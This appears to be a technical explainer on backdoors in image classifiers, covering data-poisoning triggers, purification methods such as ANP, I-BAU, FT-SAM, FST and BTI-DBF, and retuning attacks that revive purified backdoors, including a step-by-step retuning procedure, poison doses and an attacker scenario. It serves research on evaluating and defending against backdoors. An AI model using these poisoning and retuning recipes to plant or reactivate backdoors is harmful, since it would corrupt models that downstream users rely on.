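# Retuning attacks on image classifiers purified of backdoors

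## Backdoors in image classifiers and what it means to remove one

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image one label, such as "frog" or "truck", from a fixed list. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in the classifier. The classifier works normally on ordinary images, but when an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it outputs a label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label, whatever the image shows.

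*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first described the threat. One of its examples was a classifier for American street signs that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The paper considered users who pay an outside provider to train a network and users who download a trained network and adapt it. Both would normally check the network on images held back for testing. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the network classifies them well and passes.

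### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

The attacker can create a backdoor by altering some of the training images, without touching the network. Whoever trains the network on those images unknowingly plants the backdoor.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label every image with the trigger "airplane". The attacker adds the trigger to 2,500 training images, changes their labels to "airplane" and leaves the other 47,500 images unchanged. The 2,500 altered images are the poisoned images, and their share of the training set, here 5%, is the poisoning rate.

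Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error over all 50,000 images. A poisoned photograph of a frog labelled "airplane" conflicts with the thousands of ordinary frog photographs labelled "frog". The network can resolve this conflict by using the trigger, which appears in all 2,500 poisoned images and in none of the others. It then matches the labels of the poisoned images with almost no added error on the rest. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) also point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that standard training responds more to images the network currently gets wrong, so mislabelled images strongly affect the weights.

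Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored classifier to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture. Training on poisoned images instead combines both functions in one set of weights, which is part of why a backdoor is hard to remove cleanly.

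The main experiments on retuning attacks come from Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. With a small patch as the trigger, the backdoored model classified 94.04% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the target label to 99.99% of images with the trigger. A clean model, trained without poisoned images, scored 95.07% and 0.57% on the same two measures. A user with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect a backdoor from an accuracy of 94%.

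Far fewer poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor. Turner and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network with about 75, a poisoning rate of 0.15%. Min and colleagues used rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### Four kinds of trigger

**BadNet** uses the simplest trigger, a visible patch that looks the same and sits in the same place on every poisoned image. Min and colleagues used a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner. The attacker also changes the labels of these images, so anyone looking through the training set would find frogs and trucks marked "airplane".

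**Blended.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a faint pattern into the whole image instead of stamping a patch on it. If *x* is the original image and *k* the pattern, the new image is

*x′* = α*k* + (1 − α)*x*,

where α, the blend ratio, sets the strength of the pattern. Min and colleagues used random noise as the pattern, with α = 0.1 in training and 0.2 at test time. A pixel of brightness 100 that meets a noise value of 200 thus becomes 110 in a training image and 120 in a test image. The two ratios serve different purposes. In training a weak pattern is harder for a human inspector to notice, while at test time the attacker can afford a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often as α grows.

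**SSBA.** Patches and blended patterns repeat from image to image, and many defences look for that repetition. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a trigger that differs for each image. Li, Li and colleagues jointly trained an encoder network to hide a short string of text in an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and a decoder network to recover the string. The encoder then produces the poisoned images. The added noise is invisible and varies by image, but the hidden string stays the same, and the classifier learns to associate it with the target label. Some papers call this attack ISSBA. The attack is somewhat weaker than the others when poisoned images are scarce. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the trigger worked on 96.38% of test images at a 5% poisoning rate and on 79.98% at 1%.

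**Label-consistent (LC).** Turner and colleagues wanted poisoned images that would survive human inspection, so they left every label correct. If the target label is "airplane", the attacker poisons only photographs of airplanes. Adding only a trigger patch does not work well, because the network can already recognise an airplane by its shape and learns little from the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned this way, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder for the network to recognise before adding the patch. They computed pixel changes that would cause another network to misclassify each image, but kept them small enough that a person would still agree with the label. The network then had to rely on the patch to classify these images correctly. They also repeated the patch in all four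 corners, because training programs routinely flip and crop images and can lose a patch that appears in only one.

Leaving the labels correct also limits how many images the attacker can poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a poisoning rate of 10% requires poisoning every image in the target class. Turner and colleagues found that a network trained on such a set depends entirely on the trigger and fails on target-class images without it. This probably explains why clean accuracy under LC in Min and colleagues' results fell from 94.86% at a 5% rate to 85.80% at 10%, a loss roughly equal to one of the ten classes.

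### Datasets and measurements

Two fractions describe how a model behaves. Clean accuracy is the number of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, divided by the number of ordinary test images. The attack success rate, or ASR, concerns test images to which the evaluator has added the trigger:

ASR = (triggered images that the model assigns to the target label) / (all triggered images).

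Turner and colleagues compute ASR only on images whose true class is not the target class. Otherwise, if the target class were airplane, every correctly classified airplane would count as a success for the attacker, and even a clean model would have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10. Excluding those images leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test images, so the clean model's ASR of 0.57% amounts to about 50 images. The model would have mistaken most of these for the target class even without the trigger, so the realistic floor for ASR is slightly above zero.

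A model with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered images. For example, it may no longer label a triggered frog as an airplane but label it as a cat instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore also report robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, which is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. They found that defences restored the true label less fully on datasets with more classes.

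BackdoorBench is a shared code library and benchmark for this field. Its 2024 version contains 20 attacks and 32 defences, evaluated in 11,492 attack-defence pairings. Min and colleagues built their experiments on it and used two datasets besides CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. For these two harder datasets, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 and the BadNet trigger at a 5% poisoning rate.

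| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned training images | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,500 | 95.07% | 94.04% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2,500 | 79.70% | 78.91% | 99.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 73.88% | 72.60% | 99.01% |

The backdoor lowers clean accuracy by about one point on each dataset. Min and colleagues left LC out on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet because it did not reliably plant a backdoor there. Both datasets have only 500 training images per class, so an attacker who leaves the labels correct cannot come near a 5% poisoning rate.

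### What purification is for

Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor could train a new one on trustworthy data, but many users have too little such data to train a comparable model. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which a user has downloaded a model from a platform such as Hugging Face and has a small set of clean images, 5% of the training data in the paper's experiments.

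Purification tries to repair a backdoored model using the small set of clean data the user has. Some methods prune the network by switching off the neurons most likely to serve the backdoor. Others fine-tune it by continuing training on the clean set, often with additional constraints. The aim is to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to that of a clean model while losing as little clean accuracy as possible.

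By these two measurements, purification often works very well. FST, a fine-tuning method that Min and colleagues tested, cut the ASR of the CIFAR-10 model with the BadNet trigger from 99.99% to 0.78%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.04% to 93.89%. The purified model misclassified about 70 of the 9,000 triggered images as the target class, compared with about 50 for the clean model.

Raising the poisoning rate can make a backdoor either harder or easier to remove. Wu and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. They examined LC on CIFAR-10 more closely. At a 5% rate, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, and they suggest that fine-tuning hardly changed the weights because it had little to correct. At 10%, the model classified 92% correctly, and its internal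 activity changed much more. This explanation may not extend to other triggers, since LC at 10% is unusual in that the attacker has poisoned the whole target class.

### A trigger that fails and a backdoor that is gone

An attack success rate (ASR) below 1% shows that the original trigger no longer works on a purified model with its present weights, but part of the backdoor may remain. Purification may have erased what the network learned from the poisoned images, or it may have changed the weights just enough to keep the trigger from affecting the output. ASR is equally low in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who intends to train the model further or whose attacker might try a modified trigger.

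Zhu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, complete backdoor unlearning, which requires the purified model to give the same outputs as the clean model on both ordinary and poisoned images. A low ASR is not enough to meet this standard, because the purified model must also classify a triggered frog as the clean model would. In practice, a user has no clean model to compare with. The definition also covers only outputs, so a model could in principle meet it on every image tested and still recover the backdoor with only slight further training.

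Another approach is to look inside the network. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, identified the neurons in a backdoored model that react most to the trigger. They then compared those neurons' activity on triggered images in the backdoored, purified and clean models, using a scale on which the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model 1. Purified models scored high even when their ASR was close to zero, and the paper concludes that the backdoors "lie dormant". This is good evidence that something of the backdoor remains, but showing that the old behaviour can return requires trying to bring it back.

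In a retuning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the purified model on a small set of images for a few epochs, or passes through the data, and then measures the attack success rate (ASR) again. Most of the images are clean, but a few are poisoned (between 1 and 35 in Min and colleagues' experiments), so testing whether clean images alone can revive a backdoor requires separate experiments.

The poisoned images also make the result harder to interpret, because they could teach the network a new backdoor instead of reviving the old one. Min and colleagues therefore retuned a clean model in the same way. If its ASR stays low while the purified model's rises sharply, the purified model must have started with something the clean model lacked.

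The problem also occurs in models that take images and produce text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a related test to these models. After either of two existing pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, as few as 50 poisoned samples brought ASR back to a high level.

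## Preparing the purified models to be tested

A retuning attack starts from a purified model, so the tester first needs a backdoored model and several purified copies of it. The copies should come from methods that work differently, because the failure of a single method would be little evidence about purification in general. Min and colleagues used five methods. ANP prunes neurons, I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the weights on clean images, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger before fine-tuning. They also made one copy by exact purification, which uses the real trigger and serves as a reference.

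### Training the backdoored models

Min and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and DenseNet-161, which has a different layout. They trained for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1 (the learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights).

For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they gave the ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 a new final layer for the new classes and enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels. They then trained the network on the poisoned data for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. Training from scratch on these datasets would have given a clean accuracy too low for practical use. The datasets therefore also differ in how the network learned the backdoor. It learned the backdoor together with everything else on CIFAR-10, but during a short fine-tuning run on the other two.

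The target label was class 0 throughout, and each result is an average over three random seeds. The main poisoning rate was 5%. Min and colleagues did not test rates below 1% because most purification methods perform poorly at those rates even before retuning.

### Fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, is the historical starting point. It assumes that the neurons serving the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, least active first, until clean accuracy visibly drops. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

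Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested pruning and fine-tuning separately and together on CIFAR-10. Against a Blended trigger, pruning alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.31% and fine-tuning alone left it at 82.22%, but fine-pruning, which combines the two, lowered it to 8.32%. Fine-pruning needs a reasonable amount of data, however. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used only 500 clean images for fine-pruning and still measured an ASR of 65.39% with a Blended trigger.

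Plain fine-tuning often fails because, as with the LC trigger, the model already has little error on clean images, so the gradients (the directions and sizes of the weight changes that would reduce the error) are small. Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images barely changed the weights, and that neurons linked to the backdoor changed no more than the others. Each of the newer methods adds something to force larger or better targeted weight changes.

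### Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)

ANP is a method for finding backdoor neurons by disturbing a network's neurons. Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ. They chose δ and ξ between −ε and ε to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones and mostly misclassified images as the target label, although no image carried a trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images, but enlarging its weights and bias can activate it without the trigger.

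The method gives every neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and solves

min over *m* of α*L*(*m*⊙*w*, *b*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ)⊙*w*, (1 + ξ)⊙*b*),

where *w* and *b* are the weights and biases, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's value, and *L* is the average error on clean images. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance, which lowers the masks of sensitive neurons. The algorithm alternates between one step on the disturbance and one step on the masks. At the end it sets the weights of every neuron with a mask below a threshold to zero and leaves all other weights as they were. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output and would cancel the disturbance, ANP disturbs and masks the rescaling parameters instead.

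ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few values to learn and 500 clean images can be enough. With 500, ANP reduced ASR to below 1% for five of the six attacks that Wu and Wang tested, and it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 points.

Purification typically fails because of poorly chosen settings. Against the Blended trigger with ε = 0.1, one disturbance step per update left ASR at 65.19%, while ten steps reduced it to 0.90%. With ε = 0.4, ten steps did worse than one (31.34% against 0.46%), because a strong disturbance makes too many harmless neurons look suspicious. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack and reusing them on the suspect model.

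Min and colleagues instead tried pruning thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the best result, judged by both ASR and clean accuracy. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR, and so cannot choose a threshold this way. Their ANP results are therefore somewhat better than ANP would achieve in practice.

### Adversarial unlearning with implicit hypergradients (I-BAU)

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for the most damaging pattern that one could add to the images and train the model to classify correctly despite it. The objective is

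min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of *H*(δ, θ), with *H*(δ, θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ).

Here θ stands for the weights, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ for the *n* clean images and their true labels, and *C* for the maximum size of the pattern δ. The same pattern goes onto every image, as a trigger would. The defender does not know the target label, so the inner search makes the true label as unlikely as possible instead of making a particular wrong label likely.

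The obvious procedure is to find δ, update the weights with δ held fixed, and repeat. In Zeng and colleagues' tests this was unstable, and ASR varied widely from run to run. The worst pattern changes whenever the weights change, and holding it fixed is safe only if the search has found the true maximum. I-BAU therefore follows a gradient with two terms:

∇ψ(θ) = ∂*H*/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂*H*/∂δ.

The first is the direct effect of the weights on the error. The second is their indirect effect through the change in the worst pattern. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂*H*/∂δ is zero and the second term vanishes, so the correction matters when the search is only approximate. The implicit function theorem gives the missing factor,

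∂δ/∂θ = −(∂²*H*/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²*H*/∂δ∂θ,

and a few rounds of an iterative solver approximate it. Min and colleagues used five rounds and fine-tuned for 20 epochs.

Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 clean images in their main tests. With 100 images, I-BAU still reduced the ASR of one trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

I-BAU seems to remove backdoors less effectively when the images are larger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured an average ASR of 5.73% after I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and 60.54% on Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that the search for the worst pattern becomes harder as the number of pixels grows.

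### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization (FT-SAM)

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low error. Zhu, Wei and colleagues applied it to backdoors after noticing that the neurons reacting most to the trigger tend to have large weights. Their objective is

min over *w* of max over ‖*T*⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε),

where *T* is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute value of each weight, ε is now a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. For each batch of clean images the algorithm takes two steps:

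ε = ρ*T*²∇*L*(*w*) / ‖*T*∇*L*(*w*)‖, then *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w* + ε),

with η as the learning rate. The first step moves the weights to a nearby point where the error is higher. The second calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Because of the factor *T*², a weight twice as large as another with the same gradient moves four times as far in the first step. The method thus concentrates on large weights without having to identify the backdoor neurons.

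On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of FT-SAM with 2,500 clean images reduced the average ASR over ten attacks to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. If ρ is too small, part of the backdoor can keep working.

The retuning experiments in Min and colleagues' 2024 study used a simplified version of FT-SAM that runs ordinary fine-tuning with SAM as the optimiser. Min, Qin and colleagues wrote this version for comparison in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), because the original code was not yet public. There it left an average ASR of 22.09% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, most with poisoning rates of 5% or lower. The 2024 study kept the implementation but changed the settings (ρ = 1 on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on the other datasets, 20 epochs). Its results should therefore be applied to the original FT-SAM with some caution.

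### Feature shift tuning (FST)

The same 2023 paper introduced FST to deal with low poisoning rates. FST treats the network as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, followed by a final linear layer, which turns the features into a label. At a 10% poisoning rate, the features of triggered images formed a separate group, and retraining only the final layer broke their link to the target label. At 1%, the features of triggered images were mixed with those of ordinary target-class images.

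Min and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on a model with the BadNet trigger at a 1% poisoning rate:

- Retraining only the final layer left ASR at 100%, and plain fine-tuning of the whole network left it at 99.83%.
- Resetting the final layer to random weights before fine-tuning the whole network reduced ASR to 16.72%.
- Resetting and freezing the final layer, so that only the feature extractor could adapt, reduced ASR to 3.18% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.52% to 91.56%.

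The features thus had to move, but a frozen random layer was a costly way to move them. FST also resets the final layer, then trains both parts on

min over θ, *w* of E[*L*(*f*(*w*; φ(θ; *x*)), *y*)] + α⟨*w*, *w*ᵒʳⁱ⟩, subject to ‖*w*‖ = ‖*w*ᵒʳⁱ‖,

where φ(θ; *x*) are the features, *w* is the final layer and *w*ᵒʳⁱ is the final layer of the backdoored model. The inner product ⟨*w*, *w*ᵒʳⁱ⟩ is large when the two layers point the same way, so the second term turns the new layer away from the old one, and the extractor has to rearrange its features to keep the labels right. Without the constraint on length, *w* could lower the second term indefinitely by growing in the opposite direction. On the 1% model this gave an ASR of 0.01% and a clean accuracy of 92.81%.

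FST needs little data. The 2023 experiments used 1,000 clean images on CIFAR-10 and ten epochs, and the overall ASR stayed below 2% even with 50 images. FST can fail when the classifier has more than one final layer. On VGG19-BN, applying it to the last layer alone did not remove the backdoor, so it had to be applied to the whole classifier. FST also reduces accuracy on harder datasets. In Min and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Tiny-ImageNet with the BadNet trigger, clean accuracy fell from 72.60% to 65.36% under FST, but only to 70.65% under FT-SAM.

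### Trigger inversion with BTI-DBF

A defender who can recover the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, generate images that contain an estimated trigger and fine-tune the model on them with their true labels.

The estimate takes two steps. The first separates the features that the model uses for ordinary classification from those that may serve the backdoor. *BAN* (2024), a later paper on detecting backdoors, gives the objective as

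min over *m* of *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)⊙*m*), *y*) − *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)⊙(1 − *m*)), *y*),

where *g*(*x*) are the features of a clean image, *f* is the rest of the network and *m* is a mask over the features. The mask should keep the features that lead to the true label and leave out those that do not. The second step looks for changes to the image that disturb the kept features as little as possible and the others as much as possible. Min and colleagues ran 20 iterations of the first step and 30 of the second, then fine-tuned until the error stopped falling. They later used the same generated images in their own method, path-aware minimization.

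Both steps can go wrong. The objective does not limit the size of the mask, and *BAN* reports that the mask can end up full of ones. Every feature then counts as ordinary, leaving none to identify the backdoor. The recovered trigger may also be wrong. In a CIFAR-10 test in *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well, but its estimate of the Blended pattern differed greatly from the real one.

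The second finding seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' results, where BTI-DBF reduced the ASR of the Blended trigger to 0.00%. However, *REFINE* used the estimated trigger to clean incoming images, whereas Min and colleagues fine-tuned the model on it. Fine-tuning on an inaccurate trigger may stop the real one from working without removing everything the model learned about it.

### Exact purification as a reference

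Exact purification removes the uncertainty about the trigger by fine-tuning the backdoored model on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger. In Min and colleagues' recipe, the defender adds the trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images, leaves all labels unchanged and fine-tunes for 20 epochs. A frog with the trigger stays labelled "frog", so training on it corrects the behaviour that the attacker planted. Min and colleagues do not give the size of the set they used for purification.

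Exact purification requires knowing the trigger, which defenders rarely do, so it is not a practical defence. It is useful in a retuning test because it starts from the same backdoored weights as the other methods. A low attack success rate after retuning an exactly purified model can therefore show that purification is able to make a backdoored model as resistant as a clean one. Testing a clean model alone cannot show this, because it never learned the backdoor.

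### Attack success rates before retuning

FST's success against the BadNet trigger was typical. The table gives Min and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The last column gives clean accuracy averaged over the four backdoor types.

| Model | ASR, BadNet | ASR, Blended | ASR, SSBA | ASR, LC | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 99.99% | 100.0% | 96.38% | 99.99% | 94.6% |
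| ANP | 4.24% | 0.30% | 0.44% | 0.92% | 93.7% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% | 5.77% | 1.63% | 2.49% | 93.1% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% | 2.01% | 4.80% | 3.14% | 93.1% |
| FST | 0.78% | 0.81% | 0.63% | 0.41% | 94.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% | 0.00% | 2.46% | 2.64% | 92.6% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% | 3.37% | 0.53% | 0.52% | 93.5% |
| Clean model | 0.57% | 0.90% | 0.61% | 0.81% | 95.1% |

Purification lowers ASR from between 96% and 100% to below 6% in every case, and reduces clean accuracy by about two points at most. FST looks best in this table because it has the highest clean accuracy of the purified models and an ASR close to the clean model's for all four triggers. Exact purification is the only one of the six methods whose ASR stays low after retuning, but it does not stand out in this table, and on the Blended trigger it is worse than every method except I-BAU.

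An ASR below the clean model's is not a sign of a more thorough repair, because the trigger may still affect the purified model by making it less likely to predict the target label. After BTI-DBF, for example, the ASR of the Blended trigger is 0.00%, compared with 0.90% for the clean model.

Results are similar on ResNet-50, where the highest ASR after purification is 6.64%. DenseNet-161 is harder to purify, and the SSBA trigger still works on 17.34% of images after I-BAU.

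### Where the defender's clean images come from

All five methods need clean images, and experimenters usually take them from the same dataset as the training images. A real defender may have to use something else. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared several sources while keeping the number of images at 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 they used:

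- clean images that the backdoored model had already seen in training
- images from the same dataset that they had held back from training
- images with altered brightness
- synthetic images from a generative model
- external images, taken from ImageNet and shrunk to the right size.

They tested seven purification methods against seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate and ran each experiment five times.

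Images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best but were sometimes poor at removing the backdoor, for instance when plain fine-tuning was used against a Blended trigger. Unseen images could help in such cases. Wei and colleagues think unseen images push the weights further from the backdoored model, which fits the earlier explanation of why plain fine-tuning changes so little. But where training images already worked well, unseen ones sometimes raised ASR and sometimes lowered it.

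Unsuitable images mainly reduced clean accuracy. With the BadNets trigger, replacing held-back images with external ones lowered clean accuracy from 88.72% to 76.42% under plain fine-tuning and from 90.20% to 79.66% under FT-SAM. Under ANP, which changes fewer parameters, it fell from 89.03% to 82.74%. ASR stayed below 2% in all these cases.

Wei and colleagues recovered much of the loss by first making small changes to each external image so that the backdoored model classified it correctly. This raised clean accuracy under FT-SAM to 86.99%, while ASR rose slightly, from 0.80% to 1.31%.

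None of these models was retuned, so it is unknown whether the source of the images also affects how easily a backdoor returns. It could if unseen images move the weights further. A tester comparing purification methods should therefore give them all the same clean images and record whether the backdoored model saw those images in training. The original papers are not a guide to a fair comparison because the number of clean images they use ranges from 500 for ANP to 5,000 for I-BAU.

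### Models to leave out of the test

Retuning can only show that a backdoor has returned if purification had first made it stop working. If ASR is still high before retuning, a high ASR afterwards reveals nothing new. Min and colleagues left out the following CIFAR-10 cases for this reason:

- ANP on DenseNet-161 with the BadNet trigger, at a 5% poisoning rate
- FT-SAM on ResNet-18 with the Blended trigger, at 1%
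- all models with the LC trigger at 1%, because most methods could not purify them adequately.

Their detailed results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet do not include ANP or I-BAU.

Min and colleagues do not state a cut-off for exclusion. They kept the DenseNet-161 model with an ASR of 17.34% after I-BAU, and a Tiny-ImageNet model with an ASR of 11.22% for the SSBA trigger after FT-SAM. A tester should set the cut-off before retuning any model, and should also set one for clean accuracy, since a defender would not deploy a model that has lost much of its accuracy. The tester should still publish the excluded models as failures of purification. Otherwise a method that often fails outright would be judged only on the cases where it worked.

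## Building the retuning set and running the attack

Once the purified models have passed the cut-offs, the tester briefly fine-tunes each one on a small retuning set and measures the attack success rate (ASR) again. Min and colleagues took this test from earlier work, including research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. If a model relearns something much faster than a model never trained on it, the first model has probably retained part of what it learned.

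### The procedure step by step

1. Take a few images, add the trigger and give them the target label. For the BadNet trigger on CIFAR-10, the number is five.
2. Add clean images from the original training set, with their correct labels, until the retuning set has 1,000 images, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. This is 2% of the training set on all three datasets.
3. Measure the purified model's clean accuracy and ASR on test images.
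4. Fine-tune the model on the retuning set for five epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.
5. Measure clean accuracy and ASR again on the same test images.
6. Do the same with the clean model and the exactly purified model, then repeat everything with new random seeds.

With 995 clean images in the retuning set, the model must keep classifying ordinary images correctly, so a high ASR means that it responds to the trigger. If the set held only five images, all labelled "airplane", the model could reduce its error by classifying every image as an airplane. ASR would then be close to 100%, but the model would also classify nearly all ordinary frogs and trucks as airplanes. The lower learning rate on the two harder datasets is also meant to protect clean accuracy.

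Five epochs on 1,000 images is very little training. Min and colleagues do not give the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each change to its weights. With batches of 128, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each epoch takes eight gradient steps and the whole attack takes 40. Each poisoned image appears once per epoch, so the five BadNet images make 25 appearances in total. During the original training, 2,500 poisoned images appeared in each of 100 epochs, making 250,000 appearances, 10,000 times as many.

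The retuning set for the Blended trigger has one poisoned image. That image is used in only five of the 40 steps, each time alongside 127 clean images, or 103 if it falls in the short batch, that contribute to the same weight change.

A tester should fix and report the batch size because it changes the strength of the attack. Each weight change follows the average gradient over the batch, so a poisoned image contributes 1/128 of the average in a batch of 128 and 1/32 in a batch of 32. With either size, the image appears in five batches. At the same learning rate, the total effect of each image on the weights, poisoned or clean, is therefore roughly four times as large with the smaller batches. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 also raises the number of steps from 40 to 160.

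### How many poisoned images

The number of poisoned images, or the dose, depends on the trigger and the dataset. The table lists the doses Min and colleagues used and compares them with the size of the retuning set and the number of poisoned images in the original training set at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of retuning set | Compared with original poisoned images |
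|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNet | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 1 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 10 | 1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LC | 2 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNet | 25 | 2.5% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 10 | 1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSBA | 35 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNet | 25 | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSBA | 35 | 1.75% | 0.7% |

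Min and colleagues describe the dose of poisoned images as less than 1% of those used in training. This is true in most settings, but on CIFAR-100, 35 SSBA images are 1.4% of the original 2,500, and 25 BadNet images are exactly 1%. The description is also wrong for CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate if the usual dose was used there, because ten SSBA images are 2% of the 500 poisoned images in that training set.

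The poisoned share of the retuning set matters more to the outcome because it determines how often the trigger appears during the attack. This share is not always small. For SSBA on CIFAR-100 it is 3.5%, not far below the 5% used to plant the backdoor, although the retuning run is much shorter.

Several other choices can affect the result, and Min and colleagues leave them open:

- They do not specify whether the poisoned images in the retuning set are ones that the backdoored model saw in training. New images are the safer choice, because a model might recover particular images it had memorised.
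- For Blended, they used a weaker pattern in training than at test time but do not give the blend ratio for the retuning image.
- Ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights that ANP set to zero away from zero again unless the tester holds them there. Either choice is defensible, but they answer different questions. Letting the weights move tests the model as a later user would probably train it, while holding them at zero tests whether the remaining neurons can carry the backdoor.

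### Who could run the attack

Two kinds of people could retune a purified model on poisoned images. One is an auditor who wants to know how well a purification method works. The auditor has usually planted the backdoor for this test, and so knows the trigger and the target label. Min and colleagues ran their experiments as auditors, with full access to the purified model's weights.

The other is an attacker who slips poisoned images into data that a user will later train on. Min and colleagues point out that users often fine-tune purified models for their own tasks. Whoever planted the original backdoor already knows the trigger and needs only to get a few more poisoned images into the user's new data. The user then unknowingly carries out the retuning.

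| | Auditor | Attacker who poisons later data |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target label | Must know both | Must know both |
| Access to the weights | Needed | Not needed |
| Purification method | Can choose it | Need not know it |
| Images for fine-tuning | Chooses all of them | Supplies a few |
| Learning rate, epochs, batch size | Sets them | The user sets them |
| Clean model for comparison | Needed to interpret the result | Not needed |

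The attacker may also need to control the labels. For BadNet, Blended and SSBA, the new images must have the target label even though most of them show something else. A user who labelled the images would give them their true labels, and correctly labelled images with the trigger would train the model to ignore the trigger, much as exact purification does. LC avoids this problem because its poisoned images belong to the target class.

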